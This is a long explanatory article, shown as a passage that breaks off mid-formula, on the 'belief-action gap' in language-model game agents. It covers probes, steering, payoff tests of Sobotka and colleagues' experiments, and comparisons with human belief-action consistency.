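# The belief-action gap in language-model agents

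## Beliefs, best responses and how they are measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works as an agent when a second program takes its output as a move in a game or a command in a longer task. Many of an agent's decisions depend on something it cannot observe, such as a rival's cards or an opponent's habits, so it must estimate it and choose an action that suits the estimate. A model may accurately forecast its opponent's next move and still choose an action that is worse, given that forecast, than another available action. The belief-action gap is the payoff the agent loses by choosing the worse action.

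"Belief" here has the narrow meaning it has in game theory, a probability distribution over something the agent cannot observe. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) prefer this meaning in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* because experimenters set the hidden quantity in a game, so they can check any estimate of it against the truth. Open-ended questions about the world often do not allow this check.

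### From a written game to a move

In the simplest experiments of Sobotka and colleagues, the model receives the whole game as a one-page prompt in plain English. The prompt explains that the model plays repeatedly against one other player, that both choose action A or B at the same time, and how many points each combination earns. It then lists the moves and payoffs of earlier rounds and asks for a single letter. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as choosing A with probability 0.7 in every round. The prompt omits this strategy, so the model can only infer it from the history.

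The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Experimenters need only the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" here, which together make up the model's mixed policy. A setting called temperature affects which action the model plays. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 plays A every time. At temperature one, it plays A in about six rounds out of ten.

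### The best response in a worked game

Suppose action A earns 2 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 6 and 5 points, respectively.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff at a 0.7 belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Action B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability under the belief. With a belief of 0.7 that the opponent plays A, action A is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points and action B is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff under a given belief, in this case B. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to a hidden possibility s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of action a when s is true. Then:

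best response to b = the action a that maximises Σ b(s) · u(a, s)

The sum runs over every possibility s. In the worked game there are only two, the opponent's A and the opponent's B.

A player whose belief of 0.7 is exactly right, but who chooses A with probability 0.6, earns an average of 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 5.7 = 4.56 points a round. Tossing a coin earns 4.75, so a player with a perfect forecast can do worse than one with no forecast. At temperature zero, the same player would choose A every time and earn only 3.8.

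Conversely, a poor forecast may do no harm. If p is the probability that the opponent plays A, action B leads action A by an average of 7p − 3 points, so B is the best response for any p above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the opponent's true rate is 0.7, a belief of 0.5 is quite inaccurate but still favors B, so the agent loses no points by acting on it. A belief of 0.4 favors A, which scores 1.9 points a round less than B. The accuracy of a belief and the quality of the play that follows from it therefore need to be measured separately.

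A player's belief about the opponent does not affect the best response when one action is dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than every alternative whatever the opponent does. The worked game has no dominant action, since A is better against B and B is better against A. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, B is dominant. It earns 9.6 points against 4.2 for A if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 against 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that answers A there has made some mistake other than misjudging the opponent. Games with a dominant action are common in this kind of experiment. When experimenters draw each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, half of all games have one, because each action has an even chance of being better against either move. A model's average payoff over many random games therefore depends partly on whether it finds the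 dominant action, which requires no estimate of what the opponent will do.

The formula scores a single round, so it also assumes that a move does not affect what the opponent does later. This is true of the fixed opponents in these experiments. But the prompt includes a warning that players may adapt their strategies over time, and a model that believed it could have a reason to give up points now to get a better response from the opponent later. It could also have a reason to mix A and B at random, since an opponent who learns from past moves can exploit a predictable player. These reasons may explain some departures from the one-round best response, although such departures earn no extra points against a fixed opponent.

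### Getting at the belief

The calculation needs a number such as 0.7, and there are two ways to get one out of a language model.

The obvious way to measure a model's belief is to ask the model. Sobotka and colleagues give it the same game text but replace the request for a move with a question about the opponent. If the question is about a strategy, the model writes a probability for each action. If it is about a hidden playing card with a value from 1 to 20, the experimenters read the probabilities that the model assigns to the twenty number tokens. The answer is the model's verbal belief. Because it comes from a separate run on slightly different text, it may not match whatever estimate the model used to choose its move. For this reason, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such answers from its calculation of the gap.

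*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that the numbers people state are also imperfect measures of their beliefs, and proposes a test of whether it is useful to describe a model as having beliefs. If a model acts as though it holds a belief, an observer should be able to use a single underlying number to reconstruct, fairly accurately, both its answers to several different questions and its actions. If no such number exists, describing the model as having a belief adds nothing. The paper concludes that for highly capable models, at least in the settings it studies, the description does help predict behaviour.

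The other way is to look inside. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. This vector is the hidden state. The one that matters most belongs to the last token of the prompt, since anything that influences the choice of the next token must be present there. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from this vector:

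estimate = softmax(W · h + c)

Here h is the hidden state, while W and c are a table and a list of weights that the experimenters fit. They run the model through thousands of games with a different opponent in each, record the hidden state at the moment of choice, and adjust W and c so that the formula predicts the opponent's true strategy as accurately as possible. The language model stays unchanged. For the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues collected 4,000 games and used 65% to fit the probe, 15% to choose its settings (including which layer to read) and 20% to test it. The probe's output on a new game is the internal belief.

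The experimenters keep the formula simple because a more powerful probe could itself infer the opponent's strategy from traces of the game history in the vector. They would then credit the model with an inference that the probe had made. Even a linear probe carries some risk of this, particularly when the target is close to a plain count of the opponent's past moves, so the same team also fitted a linear predictor to the raw game information as a check.

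A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose an action. Activation steering is one way to test whether it does. The experimenters add a vector to the hidden state while the model runs and measure whether the action probabilities change. Sobotka and colleagues use the probe's weights as the direction and try five strengths, from 1 to 20 times the vector. In the worked game, steering the hidden state towards "the opponent mostly plays B" should raise the probability of action A, because 8 then becomes the more likely payoff. To check whether steering had the right effect, they compare the steered model with the same model in a game where the opponent actually plays that way.

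They use the total variation distance between two probability distributions both for this comparison and to measure the error of a belief about a strategy. With only two actions, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of A, so a belief that an opponent plays A with probability 0.5 is off by 0.2 if the opponent plays A at a rate of 0.7. The observation-belief gap is the difference between the measured belief and the truth.

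### Three failures behind one bad move

If a player in the worked game keeps choosing A against an opponent who plays A 70% of the time, an onlooker can see that the player is losing points but cannot tell why.

A wrong belief would explain the choice of A. If the player puts the opponent's rate of A at 0.3, action A looks worth 6.2 points and action B 5.3, so A is the best response to a mistaken forecast. A wrong valuation of outcomes would also explain it. The player could have the right forecast but treat the 8-point outcome as if it were worth 15, which raises the value of A to 5.9, above that of B. Or the player may have both the forecast and the payoffs right and still choose wrongly, perhaps because it prefers the letter A. Okcu and colleagues base their analysis on this division because each failure needs a different fix. A longer record of the opponent's moves could correct a wrong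 belief, but it would not change a preference for the letter A.

Wrong valuation is easy to overlook when the prompt states the game's payoffs. But Sobotka and colleagues raise the possibility that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, shifts a model's effective aim away from collecting the most points. Their sample prompt also states the opponent's points, which are higher when the model chooses action A, whatever the opponent does (6.5 against 3.8, or 8.9 against 5.3). A model that ranked outcomes by the opponent's points would therefore choose A every time. It would seem to play very badly if judged by its own points, even though nothing was wrong with its belief or the step from belief to action.

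When a task has no stated payoffs, researchers have to estimate the valuation too. Okcu and colleagues study agents that move through a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal, where individual steps have no score. They therefore fit a value to each position so that the model's observed moves become as likely as possible, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The fit is loose, since the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of unseen actions before the model had reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for a blind guess among four directions. Any gap calculated from these values is therefore uncertain too, especially before reasoning.

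With a belief and a valuation in hand, the size of the gap is a subtraction:

belief-action gap = expected payoff of the best response − expected payoff of the chosen action

Both terms use the agent's own measured belief. For the player with 0.6 on A, the gap is 5.7 − 4.56 = 1.14 points a round. Okcu and colleagues compare the gap with the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain from seeing the hidden state before choosing. In the worked game, a player who could see the opponent's move first would answer A with B and B with A, for an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 points. Perfect information is worth 6.6 − 5.7 = 0.9 points. The player with 0.6 on A falls 2.04 points short of 6.6, of which 1.14 come from not choosing the best response to its belief and 0.9 from not knowing the opponent's move.

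Those 0.9 points should not count against the player. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) raises the same issue for long business simulations with a hidden state, such as a supplier who has begun to fail. It argues that measuring the loss from not acting on a correct inference requires knowing how much the inference was worth, and that the reference player must lack exactly the information the agent lacks. It therefore compares each agent with a player that applies probability theory to the same observations. A score of 1 means the agent matches this player, and 0 means it does no better than a simple rule that ignores the warning signs.

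Actions can be scored using the agent's belief, as in the formula above, or by what they earn against the actual opponent, as Sobotka and colleagues do. The two methods usually agree when the belief is accurate, but they can disagree sharply when it is not. Suppose a player in the worked game has a belief of 0.4 when the true rate is 0.7, and plays B. Under that belief A is worth 5.6 and B 5.4, so the player shows a belief-action gap of 0.2. Against the real opponent, however, B earns 1.9 points more than A, the best response to the mistaken belief. The mistaken belief and the failure to act on it cancel out, so the play would look perfect in a study that measured only points.

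### Where the terms come from

The older and broader term is the "knowing-doing gap", which entered the study of language-model agents through game benchmarks in late 2024. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games. The hardest was NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Models often left the dungeon soon after the start, even though they correctly answered in a separate conversation that leaving meant instant death. They also kept dying from eating rotten food, even though they knew it could kill them.

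These cases show that a model can give the right answer when asked, but not that the answer was available to it during play, when nobody asked. Another case from the same benchmark is harder to explain this way, because models died from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

A month later, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) adopted the term and tied it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's notion of "know-how". Its example was chess, where models showed detailed expert knowledge when asked in words but almost always lost to a deliberately weakened version of the Stockfish chess program. This is a gap between general knowledge and skill. *LMAct* did not measure a model's estimate of a hidden quantity or compute the best move given that estimate.

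As the term spread, it came to cover different kinds of failure. *VideoGameBench* (2025) applied it to models playing a Zelda game that correctly noted a door at the bottom of the screen, then pressed "down" repeatedly regardless of where their character stood. The models may have failed to act on what they knew, but they could equally have been wrong about where the character was, since the same paper reports that they often misread the screen. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) made the idea more precise by comparing a model's written calculations with its choices in gambling problems known as bandits. Related work uses the term "belief-behavior consistency". *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asks a model how a person's traits affect how much money they hand over in a trust game, then checks whether the people it simulates behave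 that way.

The term "belief-action gap" first appeared in this literature in 2026. Sobotka and colleagues use it for the failure to turn internal or verbal beliefs into the best available action. They found that in about 95% of their two-action games, the best response to a model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Okcu and colleagues gave a formula for the gap in October. The term requires more than the older phrase did: a probability for the hidden quantity, a value for each outcome, and the loss in expected value when the chosen action is worse than the best one.

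## The case that models hold accurate beliefs and choose badly

A losing move can come from a wrong belief, a wrong valuation or a wrong choice, and Sobotka and colleagues attribute much of the problem to wrong choices. They argue that the model's hidden state contains a usable estimate of the opponent when the model chooses, but the model fails to turn that estimate into the action that earns the most. To support this, they have to show that the estimate is good and that the model plays worse than the estimate allows.

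### The models and the games

The team studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experiments need access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not expose when they offer a model only over the internet. The team chose the largest versions below 100 billion weights in widely used families because smaller models had failed to follow the rules or the answer format.

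The two-action games described earlier are the simplest of the three kinds. In most of them, the hidden quantity is the opponent's probability of playing A. In a variant with no earlier rounds, the target is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The model has to work out this equilibrium from the payoffs in the prompt.

Generalized Kuhn Poker is a larger version of a poker game with two players and three cards. Three copies of a model each receive one card from a deck of twenty and bet over up to three rounds. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins the pot. The hidden quantity is an opponent's card.

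The Chameleon is a party game, played here with four players. Everyone sees a list of sixteen words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which one is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or, if caught, by guessing the word. The chameleon therefore has to infer the word, while the others have to infer who the chameleon is.

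### Internal beliefs against verbal ones

For four of these five targets, the experimenters took a linear probe's output as the model's internal belief. They tested the probe on games left out of its training and compared its accuracy with that of the model's verbal belief and two baselines. One baseline guessed at random, and the other always gave the most common value in the training games, or the average value when the target was a probability distribution.

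| Hidden quantity | Game | Test games | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | Two-action games | 800 | Internal |
| Nash equilibrium | Two-action games without a history | 800 | Internal |
| Opponent's card | Generalized Kuhn Poker | 400 | Internal |
| Chameleon's identity | The Chameleon | 230 | Internal |
| Secret word | The Chameleon | 230 | Verbal |

Internal beliefs beat both baselines on all five targets. Verbal beliefs were sometimes only slightly better than guessing the most common value, and for the Nash equilibrium they were worse. Anyone who judged these models by their stated forecasts would underestimate the information inside them.

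The secret word is an exception because the experimenters measured it differently. A linear probe has a fixed set of outputs, such as the twenty card values, but the candidate words change from one game to the next. A probe with one output for each word would have almost no examples to learn from. The experimenters instead compared the hidden state with the model's own vector for each candidate word and treated the closeness of the match as the internal belief. This method is cruder than a probe, so the verbal reports' better score on this target is weak evidence about whether the models hold the information.

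The comparison on the other four targets has a weakness. The experimenters trained the probe for the opponent's strategy on 2,600 games labeled with the right answer, but they did not correct the verbal beliefs in the same way. If a model always said 0.6 when the truth was 0.7, a trained formula could correct the error, but the verbal answer would stay wrong. Some of the advantage over the verbal answers may therefore come from the probes' training. The verbal belief did better only on the one target without a trained probe. A fairer comparison would fit a similar correction to the verbal answers.

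The advantage does not seem to depend on the wording of the prompt. It persisted when Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions Z and Y, and when they presented the two-action game as a chief executive's business decision. It also appeared in most tests of Qwen3 models that had not been instruction-tuned.

Internal beliefs are much less accurate when the inference takes several steps. In one experiment, the opponent is one of two types, and the probe is used to identify which. In the easiest condition, the prompt states how often each type plays A, so inferring the type only requires comparing the opponent's past moves with two numbers. In the next, these numbers also depend on whether the round is "red" or "blue", and accuracy falls below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the hardest, the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type, and accuracy is sometimes barely above chance.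 The claim that models hold accurate beliefs is therefore best supported for simple quantities, such as how often an opponent plays A.

### The payoff test

The evidence for bad choices comes from 1,000 two-action games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. In each game, the experimenters record the probabilities the model assigns to A and B, along with its internal and verbal beliefs about the opponent. They then calculate the average points per round that five players would earn against the real opponent. The first is the model itself, playing A and B with its own probabilities. The second plays the best response to the model's internal belief, and the third plays the best response to its verbal belief. A player who tosses a coin serves as the floor, and a player who knows the opponent's true strategy serves as the ceiling.

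In the earlier game, where the opponent plays A 70% of the time, a probe reading of 0.6 would still favor action B, which earns the maximum of 5.7 points. A model that plays A with probability 0.6 earns 4.56, so the test would record a gain of 1.14 points from acting on the probe's output.

Playing the best response to the model's internal belief earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the 1,000 games. For Llama, this strategy achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between the payoff from choosing at random and the highest achievable payoff.

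The paper's sampling rules allow a rough conversion into points. If the opponent's rate of playing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as in the games used to train the probes, a player who chooses by coin toss averages 5 points a round, and the highest possible average is about 6.35. Llama's own play would average about 5.46, and the best response to its internal belief would average about 6.3.

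The test shows that a second player who saw only the payoff table and the probe's output, and who picked the action with the higher expected payoff, would beat the model. This holds whether the model relies on the probed estimate, relies on some other estimate, or ignores the opponent altogether. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how the model uses the vector that the probe reads, or on the effects of steering, which are weak and open to several interpretations. Sobotka and colleagues add that the same gap appears with verbal beliefs, where the model writes out the forecast itself and no probe is involved.

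They also stress that once the estimate is available, the model only has to compare two weighted averages, since the payoffs are in the prompt. A linear probe can read the estimate from the hidden state, and every component of the model that reads the hidden state also begins with a linear operation, so later layers could easily use the estimate.

But the test covers less than the evidence on beliefs does. It includes only the two-action games, and the belief it uses, about the opponent's strategy, is the easiest of the five to infer. A simple linear predictor given the raw game record infers this strategy almost as well as one given the hidden state. The second player could do nearly as well by counting the opponent's past moves.

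### What the 95% figure measures

The 95% figure is almost no evidence of how well the model plays. A mixed policy earns a weighted average of what the two actions earn, so it always does worse than the better action and better than the worse one. The best response to a belief is a single action, so it beats the model's mixture if that action is the better one against the real opponent and loses to it if that action is the worse one. The probabilities in the model's mixture affect the size of the difference but not which policy earns more.

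In the worked game, a model that gives B a probability of 0.99 falls short of the best response by 0.019 points, and the game still counts towards the 95%. A game in which the model gives each action a probability of 0.5 also counts. Apart from ties and rounding, the 95% is the share of games in which the internal belief favored the better action.

Even as a measure of the belief, it needs a benchmark, such as a player who ignores the history and always assumes that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B. Under the same sampling rules, this player would find the better action in about 86% of games and cover about 87% of the distance from the coin-tosser to the ceiling. The internal belief does better, so it carries useful information about the opponent. But most of the available points require only a comparison of the two actions' average payoffs. Llama's 34.4% is far below what this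 player would earn, so the model's main trouble in these games cannot be a failure to use what it has learned about the opponent.

The 34.4% is better evidence of bad play than the 95%, because it takes the size of each loss into account. A model that chose the worse action only when the two were nearly equal would score close to 100%. A player who chose the better action with a probability of 67% in every game would get the same result as Llama.

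That equivalence also shows how much the result could depend on temperature. At temperature zero, a player who gives the better action a 67% probability in every game would always choose it and lose nothing. The models generated their outputs at temperature zero, but the payoff test scores the probabilities they gave each action. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the comparison using only each model's most probable action, but they report this check in one sentence, without a figure. It therefore remains unclear how much the models lost as they actually played. Llama is unlikely to resemble the player who always gives the better action 67%, because its probabilities favour the letter A, and that bias can persist at temperature zero.

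### Games that need no belief

Some of Llama's loss must come from games in which beliefs about the opponent do not matter. Half of random two-action games have a dominant action, meaning one that is better against both of the opponent's moves. Each action has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of being dominant, and they cannot both be, so the chance that one of them is dominant is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

*Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) proves the general version for a player with two actions. If the opponent has n possible moves, the probability that the player has a dominant action is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. The result depends only on which payoff is larger, so it holds for any continuous distribution of independent payoffs. When both players have three actions, similar reasoning gives 3 × (1/3)³, or one game in nine. This matters when comparing results from games of different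 sizes. For example, GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, largely closes the gap with two actions but not with three.

Dominant-action games also account for a disproportionate share of the points at stake. Two random payoffs between 0 and 10 differ by 3.33 on average, so a dominant action earns an average of 3.33 points more than the alternative, and a player who chooses at random loses half of that, 1.67 points. In the other games, each action is better against one of the opponent's moves, so the two advantages partly cancel. The better action leads by only 2.06 points on average, and a player who chooses at random loses 1.03.

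| | Games with a dominant action | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random two-action games | 50% | 50% |
| Average lead of the better action | 3.33 points | 2.06 points |
| Average loss from tossing a coin | 1.67 points | 1.03 points |
| Share of the distance from coin-tosser to ceiling | 62% | 38% |

A player who always took the dominant action when there was one, and tossed a coin otherwise, would cover 62% of the distance. Llama covered 34.4%. If it did at least as well as a coin-tosser in the other games, it must often have passed up dominant actions, and at least about 40% of its total loss comes from games in which the same action is best whatever the player believes. If Llama played equally well in both kinds of game, that share would be 62%.

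Sobotka and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds of game separately, and many different patterns of play could produce the same average. A model could even get that average by choosing at random in every dominant-action game and playing almost perfectly wherever beliefs matter. That pattern is unlikely, but only separate results could rule it out.

A loss in a dominant-action game still counts as a belief-action gap as defined earlier, because the model has not chosen the best response to its belief. But the model has either failed to compare payoffs given explicitly in the prompt or not tried to maximise its own points, rather than failed to act on something it knew about its opponent.

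In the paper's sample prompt, B is dominant, but the history lists rounds in which "you" played A for 4.2 points when B would have earned 9.6. The experimenters simulated histories of this kind using a random strategy in place of the model, so the model did not make these moves. Because a language model continues text, a record of its supposed past choices may lead it to choose A as well. Testing the model with its own moves in the history, or with only the payoffs and the opponent's moves, would show how much this matters.

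Another possibility is that instruction tuning changes what a model aims for. Sobotka and colleagues raise it and respond with their tests of models without such tuning, but those tests measured the accuracy of beliefs, not the payoffs from play. They show that the difference between internal and verbal beliefs mostly does not come from tuning, but leave open whether an untuned model would pick the action that earns it more points.

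### Good choices with poor beliefs

One of the paper's additional experiments produced the opposite pattern from the payoff test. It reused the games with two types of opponent and measured how often the model chose the best response to the opponent's true type. In the hardest condition, where the probe was least able to identify the type, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86% of the time, both higher than in the easiest condition.

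Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may go straight from the history and the payoffs to an action, without first estimating the type. They also suggest that the lists of candidate strategies in the easier conditions may mislead the models. If either explanation is right, bad choices are not a fixed trait of these models, and adding relevant information to a prompt can make their play worse.

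These high rates may partly reflect the games themselves. In the hardest condition, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the prompt implies that each type of opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. When that strategy mixes both actions, the model's two actions earn the same on average. Both types of opponent in the printed example mix their actions this way. Neither choice is then a mistake, and the reported rate depends on how the experimenters treat ties.

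### The same mismatch in people

People also fail to act on their own forecasts. *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, by Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker, reports a laboratory experiment with 14 games in which each player had three actions. Participants did not choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their forecasts showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

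*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists best-response rates from seven earlier studies, ranging from 52% to 89%. Three of the studies include two-action games, with rates of 57%, 75% and 89%, where random clicking would produce 50%. These rates are not directly comparable with Llama's 67%, which is a probability weighted by the points at stake and measured against the opponent's true strategy. Still, they suggest that imperfect best responses are not peculiar to language models.

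In their own experiment, Wolff and Folli asked 55 people to choose one of four boxes. Participants won 7 euros if their box differed from the one chosen by a randomly selected person in an earlier study. Before each choice, they saw a sample of up to 360 earlier choices. They chose the best box given their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random clicking, and larger samples did not raise the rate.

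Their explanation is that a person's belief is often a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Someone unsure about an opponent may think 0.6 at one moment and 0.35 at the next, and may act on one value but report the other. In a follow-up experiment, participants often gave different probabilities when asked again after seven seconds, with no new information. On this account, each choice may be a sensible response to the person's belief at that moment, even though it conflicts with the belief the experimenter records.

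A probe gives only one estimate for each game, so a similar spread of beliefs in a language model could look like a failure to act on an accurate belief. This could explain errors in games where the best response depends on the belief. But a dominant action is best whatever the player believes about the opponent, so uncertainty cannot explain why Llama appears to have missed dominant actions.

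## The case that a decodable belief need not be one the model uses

The payoff test holds even if the model never relied on the probe's estimate of its opponent, or never made such an estimate. But the claim that a model has an accurate belief and then chooses badly implies that the model worked out what its opponent was likely to do, which a probe alone cannot establish.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the difficulty to how researchers build probes. They train the probe after the language model is finished, so its accuracy depends only on what the hidden states contain, not on how the model uses them. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data in which a certain property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. However, Belinkov also cites work in which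 models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easiest to extract. Being able to decode a property is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a trained model too, so it may have learned to compute the answer instead of reading it from the hidden states of the model being studied. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on random labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on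 the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task. The control task shows that the neural-network probe could have done nearly as well by memorising, and that even the linear probe can memorise a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

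*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks make them unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words.

Sobotka and colleagues draw new payoffs and a new opponent for every game, so a probe has nothing recurring to memorise. A control probe trained on random labels would score at chance on new games, which would make the real probe's selectivity look excellent. But the real probe could still be calculating the opponent's overall share of A moves from the history, rather than reading a share that the model keeps. A better control would be a quantity that the probe could compute from the history but that the model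 has no reason to track, such as the share of A among the opponent's moves in rounds 2, 3, 7 and 11. If a linear probe could read this arbitrary share as accurately as the overall share, its success with the overall share would not be evidence that the model tracks it.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a pattern in the hidden state should meet to count as a belief. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

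Accuracy means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because other properties can coincide with truth in the data. One group's probes classified statements as true or false from hidden states, with an accuracy above 80% on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes that had been trained on other negations. The probes had therefore found something other than the model's beliefs about what is true.

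Coherence means that the answers stay consistent when the wording changes, that they fit together logically, and that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across different subjects. Use means that the model tends to rely on the pattern, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Sobotka and colleagues use accuracy as their main criterion, since a game has a known right answer. Part of coherence is built into their probe, because the softmax makes the probabilities of A and B add up to one whatever the hidden state contains. Uniformity would require one fitted probe to work, without refitting, on prompts that present the game differently.

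Whether a model uses a belief is usually the hardest condition to test. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would act on them differently, and an observer rarely knows a model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If an experimenter pushes the hidden state towards "umbrellas do not keep people dry", a model that uses the belief should switch to the newspaper. A game with stated payoffs makes such a test easier because the payoff table determines which way the action should change.

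The condition of use also makes a belief-action gap harder to diagnose. If a model completely ignored the estimate that a probe reads from its hidden state, the estimate would fail this condition. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, it would not count as a belief, so there would be no gap between belief and action. Evidence that a model disregards the probed estimate is therefore also evidence against calling it the model's belief.

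### Pushing the estimate and watching the action

Sobotka and colleagues steered the model to test whether it uses the beliefs a probe can decode. In the two-action games, they used the probe's weights to push the hidden state towards a different strategy for the opponent. In poker they pushed it towards a higher card in the opponent's hand, and in The Chameleon towards a different secret word. They chose the strength of the push using 50 separate trials.

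The target was how the model played in a counterfactual game where the hidden quantity really had the new value, such as a poker hand in which the opponent held a stronger card and bet accordingly. The experimenters recorded how often steering moved the model's action probabilities closer to this target, treating 50% as chance.

In the two-action games, steering moved the model in the right direction in about 70% of 300 trials. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. Steering was also at chance in The Chameleon, but that result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the belief. The steering vector there came from the crude word-matching method that had decoded the secret word poorly, and adding a vector that barely tracks a belief is unlikely to change that belief.

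The 70% figure suggests that the probed direction has some influence on the action, but it does not measure how much. Suppose a model plays A with probability 0.6 in the original game and 0.8 in the counterfactual one. A push that raises the probability to 0.61 counts as much as one that raises it to 0.8. A push of the same size in a random direction would also be a better baseline than 50%, because any large push might shift the probabilities systematically, for instance towards one letter.

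The target is hard to meet because one added vector cannot reproduce every effect of the opponent really playing differently. Different play changes the whole history in the prompt, including the letters it contains and the points the model received. A model that tends to repeat letters it has just read would respond to the new history without forming any view of the opponent.

There is also a mathematical reason why a direction that is good for reading an estimate from the hidden state may be poor for changing it. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals s + n, where s is the estimate and n is something unrelated, and another equals n alone. A probe recovers s by subtracting the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Adding those weights to the hidden state raises the first number, as a higher s would, but it also lowers the second, which no change in s would do. Later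 layers then receive both a higher estimate and a false value for n, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally uses s.

The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Sobotka and colleagues applied the push at a layer chosen in their search for the best probe, which for the opponent's strategy was layer 10 in both Llama and Qwen3. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model holds information helps in choosing where to intervene. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, could complete correctly, such as the city a landmark is in. To locate each fact, they scrambled the subject's name in the prompt, then restored the original internal values a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing the weights at various layers.

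A fact's apparent location in the model barely predicted where editing it would work. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between apparent location and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding apparent location raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues changed stored facts, whereas steering changes a hidden state as it passes through the model, so their numbers do not apply to steering, but their caution does. Successful steering at one layer does not show that the model normally relies on that layer, since steering at another might work equally well. If steering fails, the model may still use the information through another layer. Repeating the steering at every layer would make the 70% easier to interpret. Beliefs written out in text avoid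 some of these problems, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TriEx* that the opponent profiles poker-playing models keep in their prompts affect the models' decisions.

### Checks on the probe

In other experiments, Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the probe did the inference itself. They gave a linear predictor the raw record of each game instead of Llama's hidden state. The record included the payoff table, the round number, and the moves and payoffs of every earlier round. When the target was the opponent's type, the predictor also received the candidate strategies or payoff tables. It was almost as accurate as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, but it stayed at chance for the Nash equilibrium and the opponent's type, where the probe did well above chance.

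A linear formula can scale its inputs and add them up, but it cannot multiply one by another, and inferring the type takes a multiplication. In one sample prompt, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. The midpoint is 0.455. If f is the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, the record is closer to the first type whenever this product is positive:

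(f − 0.455) × (0.28 − 0.63)

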